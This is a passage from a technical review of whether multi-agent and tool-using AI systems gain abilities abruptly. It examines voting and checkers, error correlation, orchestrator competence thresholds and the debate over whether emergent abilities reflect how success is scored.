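| 10 attempts, checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts | 81.3% | 99.0% | 3.1 |

At p = 60%, replacing a perfect checker with one that catches 99% of errors lowers the success rate of the whole task from 90% to 0.1%. The system makes hundreds of wrong attempts over a thousand steps, and the checker accepts several of them. If it accepted only 1 wrong attempt in 10,000, the task would succeed 84% of the time.

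Rejecting correct attempts does less harm. A checker that rejects a fifth of them but never accepts a wrong one moves the climb to between p = 57% and p = 75%, still a fairly narrow range.

Lean, the proof checker in Hilbert, is close to a perfect checker, but most work has nothing comparable. Zeng and colleagues' programming agents missed half of the errors in their own work. A checker with that miss rate would at best double the odds that an accepted step is correct.

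### Thresholds in very deep systems

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) traces the mathematics of unreliable agents to John von Neumann's 1956 theorem about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Von Neumann's basic component took the majority of three inputs and could itself make mistakes.

Suppose each such component flips its output with probability ε, and the machine has many layers, each voting on independent results from the one below. If the original inputs are better than chance, the error rate settles at about 1% when ε is 1%, 15% when ε is 10%, and 38% when ε is 16%. Once ε reaches one-sixth, the layers add errors at least as fast as voting removes them, and the error rate approaches 50%.

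This threshold is sharp, but the final error rate rises towards 50% without a jump, ever more steeply as ε approaches one-sixth. If ε instead stays fixed below one-sixth while the original inputs become more accurate, the output of infinitely many layers jumps from usually wrong to usually right as input accuracy passes 50%.

Any real machine has finitely many layers, so its curve is smooth. Making the curve nearly vertical takes a very large number of inputs. With ε at 1%, for example, turning inputs that are 51% accurate into an output that is 98% accurate takes 12 layers and 531,441 independent inputs.

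Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, develop a similar theory for AI agents. Many agents answer the same yes-or-no question, groups of b agents send their votes to a parent, and each parent passes the majority view up the tree. Three constraints limit the system:

- A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which caps the number of messages that a parent can receive.
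- Messages lose information. If a parent misreads a vote with probability e, the reliability of the channel is γ = 1 − 2e.
- Agents share errors. In the model, the votes in a group are all copies of one vote with probability ρ, and otherwise they are independent.

The first constraint is the reason for having a tree. If one agent could read everything, it would do at least as well as any hierarchy, because passing information upwards can lose some of it but can't add any.

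Liu and colleagues measure signal as the system's accuracy minus its error rate, so a coin flip has a signal of zero. When the signal is weak, each layer multiplies it by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

where g is the gain from a majority vote of independent agents. It is 1.5 for groups of three, 1.875 for groups of five, and grows roughly with the square root of the group's size. They prove that if α is 1 or less, a deep tree sinks to chance. If α is above 1, any signal above zero grows until it reaches a fixed level.

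For example, suppose groups have five members and parents misread 20% of votes, so γ is 0.6. If ρ is 0.2, α is 1.02 and a deep tree settles at about 65% accuracy. If ρ rises to 0.3, α falls to 0.97 and the tree settles at 50%. As in the older theory, accuracy drops steeply but continuously as α falls toward 1.

A tree that amplifies the signal can still be a worse use of computing power than one stronger agent. Suppose parents misread only 5% of votes and ρ is 0.2. Then α is 1.53, and doubling the number of agents raises a weak signal by about 20%. If doubling one agent's computing power would raise its signal by more than 20%, the single agent is the better choice.

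Liu and colleagues tested the boundary only in synthetic simulations built on the theory's assumptions. These simulations can confirm the mathematics, but they can't show that language models behave like the voters in the theory.

### Copies of one model share their errors

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose that on one step in ten, chosen at random, all the votes are copies of a single answer, so voting achieves nothing. With p at 90%, at least 1% of steps will then be wrong however many votes the system takes, and a task of 1,000 steps will almost never succeed. To go from 10% to 90% success, p has to rise from 97.7% to 99.9%, which is again a 22-fold fall in errors. Shared errors therefore limit how much voting can steepen the curve.

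Meyerson and colleagues found errors of this kind even in their simple puzzle. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move failed both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted responses instead of trying to repair them removed some of these double errors. Very long responses were also more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of roughly 10% beyond about 700 tokens.

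Letting agents talk to each other can make the problem worse. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. After three rounds of debate, the copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions. Five independent answers were unanimously wrong on only 2.4%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results by Choi, Zhu and Li in which single answers averaged 67.0% accuracy, votes among five answers averaged 74.7%, and debates among five agents averaged 71.5%. If each answer had an independent 67% chance of being correct on every question, a majority vote of five would have reached about 80%. This comparison is rough because the averages combine 14 pairings of model and benchmark, but voting's gain of about 8 points is far from an abrupt jump.

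Debate does better when a checker screens the changes that agents make to their answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives how strict the checker must be. Suppose each round of debate is as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given correct one, and the checker approves 90% of corrections. If agents start at 80% accuracy, debate raises accuracy only if the checker approves fewer than 22.5% of harmful changes. If they start at 95%, the limit falls to 4.7%, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

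Mixing different models can also reduce shared errors. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model, the errors became less correlated, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

### Branches that do different work

In many composite systems, the agents answer different questions. An orchestrator may send one agent to read company accounts and another to read the news. If the first agent misses a fact, no other agent has a copy of it. The tree has many branches but no redundancy, so the theorems about voting don't apply.

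He models this kind of tree by counting how many findings reach the agent that writes the final answer. The expected number is

findings that arrive = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

where N is the number of findings at the bottom and k is the number of levels at which an agent summarises what it has received. C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, μ is the chance that an agent understands the brief from its parent, and δ measures how quickly findings get lost as more of them compete for attention.

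The constants come from records of real agents. In 600 research sessions, an agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many, and He's estimate of δ from individual sources is 0.34. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent carried it into its next turn 57.1% of the time, which gives C. In 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems, about one brief in sixteen went off target, so μ is 0.939.

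Of 100 findings, a single agent would keep about 12, a two-level tree about 6, and a three-level tree about 3. Each extra level keeps only 53.6% of what would otherwise arrive. These figures may overstate the losses, because He counts a search result as lost even if the agent had no use for it. The constant C comes from only one kind of hand-off, and the estimate of μ depends mostly on one software framework.

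This formula does not produce a jump in the number of findings as the agents improve. If C rose from 0.57 to 0.8, the number of findings from a three-level tree would rise smoothly to about 2.7 times its starting value. The success rate on a task that needs every finding would rise more steeply, but only because, as in any long chain, every part must succeed.

Splitting the work also keeps errors in the branches from filling up the main agent's context, and it can save money. He estimates that a two-level system delivers more than a single agent for the same spending once a task involves about 400 findings, because each agent rereads less text.

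### The 45% figure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is the best-known threshold for real multi-agent systems. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, comparing a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same maximum number of iterations.

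The 45% figure is the point where a fitted straight line crosses zero. In the statistical model, the benefit of extra agents shrinks steadily as the single agent's score rises, with no break at 45% or anywhere else. The downward slope is fairly well supported (p = 0.004), but the crossing point also depends on the estimated effect of extra agents at an average single-agent score, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). The 45% estimate could therefore easily have been a good deal higher or lower.

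Individual benchmarks don't follow the rule closely either. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change under two of the designs. In the centralised design an orchestrator directs the other agents, and in the decentralised one the agents debate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
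| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | not stated |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |

Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent have nearly the same single-agent score but opposite multi-agent results. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how the work is structured. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research separately, whereas crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps in which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

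In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the 18 comparisons between single and centralised agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On average, the centralised system scored 4.2 points lower. The loss was 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where single agents scored well above 45%, and 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench, where they scored well below it. If there were a cut-off at 45%, the larger loss should have been on SWE-bench Verified. But each comparison covers only 20 problems, so one problem changes a score by 5 points, and the data are too coarse to locate a threshold or rule one out.

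The study by Kim and colleagues also provides little evidence about voting. In their "independent" design, agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system only joins their outputs. It has no vote or checker, so it lacks the mechanism that steepens the curve in theory.

### Searching as a group

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) test theory more directly in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*. Forty agents look for a hidden combination of settings. In each round, an agent tests a partial combination and reports the result to d other agents, who drop every candidate that the result rules out. Each surviving candidate then branches into two longer ones. Wrong candidates die out if agents share enough results, but otherwise they multiply faster than the group can eliminate them.

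For tasks in which one result can rule out many candidates, the critical number of partners is about

d = 2L ln(b) / (mT)

where L is the number of possible settings, b the number of branches per candidate, m the number of tests per agent in each round, and T the number of settings in the answer. It comes to about 5.5 partners in a toy puzzle and 10.6 in a task based on software that prevents aircraft collisions. Other searches have no such threshold. When agents are guessing a password, for example, one wrong guess reveals nothing about the rest.

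The theory predicts a smooth crossover in searches of realistic length. During the short toy puzzle, the number of wrong candidates would grow eightfold if agents had no partners, stay about the same with 5 partners, and shrink to about a third with 8.

Agents that followed fixed rules matched the predictions closely in the toy puzzle, the aircraft task and a third task, finding the terms of a physical equation. In the equation task, the measured critical number was on average 17% higher than predicted.

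Zheng and colleagues describe the agreement between the theory and their results with language models as mixed. They tested four models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-6 luna. The theory assumes that agents choose their tests at random and pass on what they find, but the models picked the candidates that looked most promising, tended to follow one another, and sometimes didn't share their results. Even a perfect match would have shown a threshold in how many partners each agent has, which is a design choice, rather than in how capable the agents are.

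## Can an orchestrator suddenly become able to use a stronger tool?

Voting and retrying make a system more reliable at steps its components can already do. An orchestrator might also suddenly gain an ability when it becomes good enough to use a component that was already available.

Suppose a weak planning model has access to an expert theorem prover. The planner sends it badly stated problems, fails to call it, or misreads its results, so the prover adds almost nothing. A slightly better planner gets these things right and can suddenly use the prover's full strength. The system goes from a novice's abilities to an expert's, even though the prover hasn't changed. The jump is bigger when the unused tool is more powerful. Testing the two components separately might not predict it.

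### A bend in the curve

A small model shows how much of this argument holds. Let a be the probability that the orchestrator completes a task alone. If it delegates, it succeeds with probability q × T. Here T is the tool's strength, the chance that it succeeds when properly used, and q is the orchestrator's skill at delegating, the chance that it frames the request well, picks the right tool and handles the answer correctly. A system that always takes the better option has

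success = the larger of a and q × T

Delegating starts to raise the success rate when q reaches a / T, the competence threshold. If a is 0.3 and T is 0.95, the threshold is about 0.32. The success rate stays at 30% up to that point, then rises steadily to 48% at q = 0.5, 67% at q = 0.7 and 85.5% at q = 0.9.

The success rate changes slope at the threshold but doesn't jump, because the two options are equally good there. All of the gain from switching comes afterwards, as q keeps rising.

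The curve isn't especially steep after the bend either. If the orchestrator can't do the task alone at all, its success rate is 0.95q, so q has to rise from 10.5% to 94.7% for the success rate to go from 10% to 90%. That is an increase of 5.0 units of log-odds, slightly more than the 4.4 for a single ordinary step.

The threshold, a / T, depends on the tool's strength and on how often the orchestrator succeeds alone. An orchestrator with q = 0.55 shouldn't delegate to a tool with a strength of 0.5, because it would succeed 27.5% of the time instead of 30%. If the tool improves to 0.95, delegating succeeds 52% of the time, so a better tool can make delegating worthwhile even if the orchestrator stays the same. If the orchestrator gets better at working alone and a rises to 0.6, the threshold for the 0.95 tool rises to 0.63. If the tool is weaker than the orchestrator, a / T is above 1 and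 no amount of skill at delegating will make it worthwhile.

The threshold also falls if the orchestrator can spot a bad result and do the task itself. In the first example, noticing half of its failed delegations lowers the threshold from 0.32 to 0.19, and noticing 90% of them lowers it to 0.04. An orchestrator that notices every failure has no threshold, because delegating can waste time and money but can't lower its success rate.

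### Ways to sharpen the bend

*SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's part in using tools into planning which ones to use, constructing the call, evaluating the result and writing the final output. Suppose delegating requires all four to go right, and each does so with probability s, so that q = s⁴. Success then stays at 30% until s reaches 75%, and rises to 85.5% when s is 97.4%. This rise spans 22 percentage points of s, compared with 58 of q. In log-odds, the two ranges are much closer, at 2.5 for s and 3.0 for q. As with other chains of steps, most of the apparent sharpening comes from measuring in percentage points.

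Some designs force the orchestrator to delegate, so success is q × T even below the threshold. An orchestrator with q = 0.2 then succeeds 19% of the time instead of 30%. Adding the tool to such a system lowers the success rate below the threshold and raises it above. The curve is still smooth, but it covers a wider range because it starts near zero.

A real break can occur when developers change the design late. Suppose they withhold the tool from the orchestrator until q reaches 0.6. Success then goes from 30% to 57% in a single release. The longer they wait while q improves, the bigger the jump. Users can cause the same effect by waiting a long time to hand over whole jobs, which may partly explain why some report that agents suddenly became dependable.

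An orchestrator can also start learning late in training. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, comparing eight attempts at each task. A failed attempt earns no reward, so if all eight fail, the model has nothing to learn from. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. This rises to 8% when one in 100 succeeds, and to 57% when one in 10 does.

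Suppose, then, that learning speeds up in proportion to the success rate and slows down as failures run out. Success then follows a logistic curve over training time, and the climb from 0.1% to 10% takes slightly longer than the climb from 10% to 90%. Anyone who sees only the finished model could easily mistake this gradual improvement for a jump. Su and colleagues avoided much of the flat early part of the curve by discarding synthetic tasks that existing models couldn't solve in eight attempts.

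### Two results from 2023

An early experiment found a curve much like the one in the model. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to insert calls to outside tools into the text they were writing. They compared five models, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, that could use a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine.

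The two smallest models did about as well without the tools as with them, and tools began to help at around 775 million parameters. The exception was the Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too, perhaps because it was easier to use. The largest model scored 14.8% on one set of arithmetic problems with tool calls disabled and 40.4% with them enabled. Schick and colleagues say the ability "emerges", but their results fit a bend in the performance curve at least as well as a jump.

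Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their own scaffolds in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a short program that improves other programs by asking a language model for suggestions and keeping the best one. They then had the program improve itself over several rounds and measured how well each version handled a puzzle about finding a rule in noisy strings of bits.

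Average performance rose with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, so the difficulty of the puzzle doesn't explain its decline. The changes it proposed were generally reasonable, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly, and sometimes damaged the program meant to do the improving.

Repetition can turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in results. If each round makes a scaffold 5% better, ten rounds make it 63% better. If each round makes it 5% worse, ten rounds make it 40% worse. For any fixed number of rounds, the result still changes smoothly with the model's skill, but the change is steeper when there are more rounds. Zelikman and colleagues tested no model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so we don't know how steep the change was in their experiment. With GPT-3.5, 3 of 25 runs produced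 a gain of at least 3%, so it could improve scaffolds, but not reliably.

Both results are dated. Models with under a billion parameters can now benefit from fairly complicated tools, and automated improvement of scaffolds no longer needs the strongest model available. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a loop that repeatedly revised the scaffold around Haiku, Anthropic's small model, raised its success rate on C++ repairs from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a tool for finding duplicated code before the loop began, the rate fell to 9.3%. The tool took up steps and attention, and the loop spent rounds integrating it that it could have used to add the rules of behaviour that produced the gain in the other run.

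### Do weak models gain least from tools?

Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, found that weaker models tended to gain more from new tools than stronger ones, nearly the reverse of what we would expect if the competence threshold were the main factor. Nine open models had to find the functions in a codebase that a reported issue required changing. In one condition, they could only list files, read them and search for exact text. In another, they could also search by meaning and consult a map of how the code fits together. The table shows the share of 500 tasks on which models from the Qwen3 family named every function that needed changing.

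| Parameters | Basic tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.6% |
| 4 billion | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| 8 billion | 15.7% | 22.5% |
| 14 billion | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| 32 billion | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Even the smallest model benefited from the extra tools, and the largest benefited least. Part of the gain for small models came from formatting, since the extra tools print function names in a form that they can copy into their answers. But when Bellam scored only whether the models had found the right files, a measure that formatting can't inflate, the smallest model still gained 15 points.

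Bellam then measured one part of q directly by planting the correct code in a list of search results and estimating how often each model acted on it. The rate was 9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 24% for the 4-billion one and 40% for the 32-billion one, so larger models were much better at using what a tool returned. They also needed that help less. With basic tools alone, the largest model came across the right code in 63% of its runs, against 27–37% for small models. In terms of the model above, a and q rose together, and the extra help lost value as fast as the models got better at using it.

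Poor judgement of a tool's output caused some harm. When the extra tools returned random pieces of code, most models did about as well as they had with basic tools, but two of the small models lost 2.0 and 4.4 points.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026) gives similar evidence from agents that operate websites. Researchers had models of various strengths build tools, then gave the tools to other models. Only GPT-5-nano, which was weaker than every model that built the tools, benefited consistently. The larger GPT-5-mini gained reliably only from tools that GPT-5 had built.

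A competence threshold appears more clearly when a tool is difficult to operate. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents on multiple-choice questions with access to PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The simulator raised the scores of five stronger models by between 15.0 and 41.5 percentage points. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.5% to 23.5%, mostly because the model often failed to give an answer. With an interface that required no navigation, Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% using the same simulator, so the threshold depended on the interface.

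Some models do worse because they don't call the tool. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tests four Qwen models on diagnosing failures in computer systems, using tools that do different amounts of the analysis for them. The most advanced tool helped the three models that called it and hurt Qwen3-8B, which rarely called it. Adding a simpler tool raised all four models' scores for locating the fault by 4.7 to 30.3 points.

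### 3,975 runs in a simulated building

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, January 2026) includes a benchmark that varies the orchestrator and the components under it separately. The system it describes answers questions about a building's energy use by running simulations. An orchestrator directs 11 specialist agents, which have 72 tools between them. Jiang and colleagues tested all 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist model, using five language models that ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-4o-mini. They ran each pairing on 53 requests with three ways of planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

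The choice of orchestrator mattered most. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, even the smallest specialists did well, while better specialists improved results little under a weak orchestrator. This is consistent with the idea that a weak orchestrator can't make use of a strong tool. In tests by Kim and colleagues, however, stronger sub-agents mattered more than a stronger orchestrator. Stronger specialists in the building system were more likely to depart from a weaker orchestrator's plan, but departures were generally associated with lower accuracy.

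The scores fell into two groups. Of the runs, 50.0% scored above 70%, 46.1% scored below 30%, and only 3.8% fell in between. Jiang and colleagues call this all-or-nothing behaviour. If the orchestrator understands the request and assigns the work correctly, the later steps usually succeed, but an early mistake tends to ruin them.

Average success can rise smoothly even when the scores of individual runs form two humps. Suppose every run either works completely or fails completely. The scores form two humps whether 20%, 50% or 80% of runs work. As orchestrators improve, the share of runs that work can grow gradually, and the average can rise in a straight line even though no single run scores 50%.

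Some of the runs also had little chance of scoring near the middle, because a request that needs only one tool gets a tool-selection score of either 0% or 100%. The humps come from pooling weak and strong models, easy and hard requests, and all three planning methods, so they could appear even if each model's average changed smoothly.

The averages suggest a better candidate for an abrupt change. In one-stage planning, the orchestrator reads the full descriptions of all the tools and writes a detailed plan at once. In two-stage planning, it first chooses tools by name and then reads only their descriptions. Across the four measures of accuracy, one-stage planning averaged 26%. GPT-4o-mini could still score above 90% as the orchestrator, which implies that the other four orchestrators averaged only about 10%. With two-stage planning, the overall average was 70%, and the same four must have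 averaged about 64%.

A developer who used one-stage planning and upgraded the orchestrator to GPT-4o-mini would have seen the success rate jump by about 80 points. With two-stage planning, the same upgrade would have added about 30. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results of one-stage planning to the amount of text the orchestrator must read at once. Two-stage planning lowered the capability an orchestrator needed, enough for weaker models to succeed in most runs.

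These data can't show how reliability changes between the model sizes tested, because the five models come from three families and the 30-billion-parameter model failed partly by timing out on the available hardware. Reliability also didn't rise steadily with size. The 4-billion-parameter model scored zero in 49.3% of runs, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On requests that needed several agents, the larger of these two selected 44.2% of the right tools, and the smaller selected 57.5%.

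Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smallest model did better because it followed instructions literally, while the 4-billion-parameter model tried to plan for itself and wasn't good enough at it. Performance would dip like this if a model started relying on a new skill before it was good enough at that skill to benefit. But they tested only one model of each size, so the dip could also be a quirk of the 4-billion-parameter model.

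### A floor or a slope?

Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Harness Effect* that advanced scaffold features have a "capability floor" and cause failures when used with models below it. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. They tested six models on 22 tasks under the company's old scaffold and its new one, which, among other changes, lets a model delegate work to sub-agents. Each model's average in the table covers eight kinds of task, with delegation scored separately.

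| Model | Average, old scaffold | Change with new scaffold | Delegation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 71.0% | −3.1 points | 42% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 74.0% | +1.0 | 45% |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.2% | +2.8 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.5% | +5.0 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | +7.3 | 85% |
| Palmyra X6 | 78.9% | +7.9 | 86% |

The six delegation scores look more like a gradual rise with average score than a jump at a sharp floor. A straight line passes within 9 points of all six, with delegation rising by about 6 points for each extra point of average score. A sharp floor should split the scores into a low group and a high group, but GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 are in the middle. A logistic curve fitted to the same scores would rise from 10% to 90% delegation success over about 15 points of average score, nearly twice the range these models span.

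The slope is still steep, with delegation improving about five times as fast as the average score in log-odds. A business that needs 80% reliability would find delegation unusable with four of the models and fine with the other two, and could reasonably call that a floor. But the cut-off comes from the business's requirement, and the models' abilities show no break there.

The new scaffold does seem to have a competence threshold, below which it hurts models and above which it helps them. Of 48 combinations of model and kind of task, 30 improved and 7 got worse. All 7 involved the three weakest models, and 5 of them involved Qwen 3.6. On tasks that required connecting to outside tools, GLM 5.1 fell from 72% to 66%, while Gemini 3.1 rose from 75% to 82%. Across all the tasks, a straight line through the average changes crosses zero where the score with the old scaffold was about 73%, and the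 benefit doesn't jump at that point.

Ali and colleagues ran the old scaffold only once, so every change in the table is uncertain. Luck in that run can't easily explain the pattern, because models with lucky old scores would tend to show smaller gains, and the models with the highest old scores gained the most. The small number of tasks and the use of language models as judges are bigger problems. Palmyra X6, which came first, is also Writer's own model.

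### Training moves the threshold

Su and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to manage models stronger than itself, although the argument about idle tools suggests that an orchestrator must become fairly capable before it can do this. Its tools included web search, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and general models as strong as GPT-5. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

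| Orchestrator | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as orchestrator | not stated | not stated | 37.1% |

Qwen3-8B could barely use search and code, but its score rose more than sixfold once it could call other models, even before any special training. It mostly passed the work to GPT-5, which takes little skill because GPT-5 accepts ordinary language and can interpret a poorly framed request. Qwen3-8B scored only 4.7% without this help, while GPT-5 scores between 23% and 35% depending on its own tools, so delegating would have helped even if Qwen3-8B had wasted four-fifths of GPT-5's ability. As tools become easier to talk to, the competence needed to use them should generally fall.

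When GPT-5 had more tools, it delegated most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, and its score fell by 14 points. An orchestrator that delegates to something weaker than itself can't gain from framing its requests better, so it needs to recognize when not to delegate.

Training raised the small model's score by 6.5 points, to slightly above GPT-5's best score, and cut the average cost per question from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tools. When Su and colleagues replaced the models it could call with others it hadn't encountered in training, the small model scored 22.0%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained version and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 in the same role.

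Training carried another small orchestrator past a threshold. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose orchestrator can only delegate. They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agent on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that need several steps and tools. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 49.1% in a simple loop and 66.1% in OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator, the system scored 57.0%. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of good orchestration raised that to 68.5%, so delegating now beat using Gemini 3 Flash alone in OpenHands, though by only four of 165 questions. A strong orchestrator reached 80.0%.

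That last figure also shows a limit of the q × T model, in which the system can never do better than its tool. An orchestrator that can divide up a question, call a sub-agent several times and compare the answers can do better than the sub-agent alone, so the system's maximum performance also depends on the orchestrator.

A stronger tool also doesn't always improve the combined system. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0% on GAIA with sub-agents of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. The paper concludes that planning limits such systems. However, a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6% when every agent reasoned, so using a larger orchestrator didn't remove the limit.

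Skill at orchestration can differ greatly from general ability. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, put a wide range of models in charge of the same seven agents and gave them 679 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44.1% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.8%, but GPT-5 completed only 11.7%. The researchers think that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the other agents' reports. Reducing GPT-5's reasoning effort cut its token use by about 69% and raised the share of steps it got right from 25.1% to 30.2%. GPT-5 ranked close to the bottom, though a forecaster who assumed that q rises with general test scores would have put it near the top.

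## Is the jump only a product of how success is scored?

Every curve so far shows the share of tasks that a system completes in full. Some researchers argue that this way of scoring creates the jumps, and that a score that gives partial credit would show the same systems improving gradually. The dispute began with single language models, but it matters more for composite systems because their tasks usually have many steps.

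### Flat, then rising

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then began to improve at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models began to improve at 68 billion. Some techniques also helped only larger models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for a direct answer only in models with at least about 100 billion parameters.

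They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In one case, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging word meanings in context, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. PaLM, a much larger model without the design changes they had suggested, later beat chance on the same test.

The thresholds also depended on how developers trained the models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. Better training data may be one reason.

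Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their work, that giving credit only for an exact match to a long answer could disguise gradual gains as a jump. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss fell even among models whose accuracy was still near chance. They still considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because many of the tasks were multiple-choice and had no long answer to match.

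### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024).

They assume that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

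loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, expected accuracy is p^L. A partial-credit metric gives a different picture. Token edit distance counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and here it is about L(1 − p).

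For example, suppose a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 1, and loss is inversely proportional to the square root of model size (α = −0.5). The table shows how such models would do on five-digit answers if each digit is one token.

| Parameters | Each digit right | Wrong digits out of 5 | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 1.4 | 21% |
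| 100 billion | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 trillion | 97% | 0.2 | 85% |

On a small test, the first model would appear unable to do the task at all, even though it gets more than a third of the digits right.

When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the five-digit curve is the one-digit curve shifted to models 25 times as large, so it is no steeper.

An all-or-nothing metric therefore moves the rise to larger models, but that alone doesn't make such a gradual rise look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the apparent jump to tests with too few questions to detect low success rates and to having too few large models to fill in the curve.

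### Three tests

The first test had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the small models got exact answers more often than chance.

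This is good evidence that the scoring matters, because the outputs didn't change. It is weaker evidence that performance is smooth everywhere, since the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest and nobody tested any size in between.

For the second test, the researchers surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics.

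The survey's formula for detecting emergence divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, ignoring how far apart the sizes are. A smooth curve can therefore look emergent if there is one large gap between model sizes.

The researchers next took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answers. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also warn that some apparent jumps may be due to chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations where one could appear.

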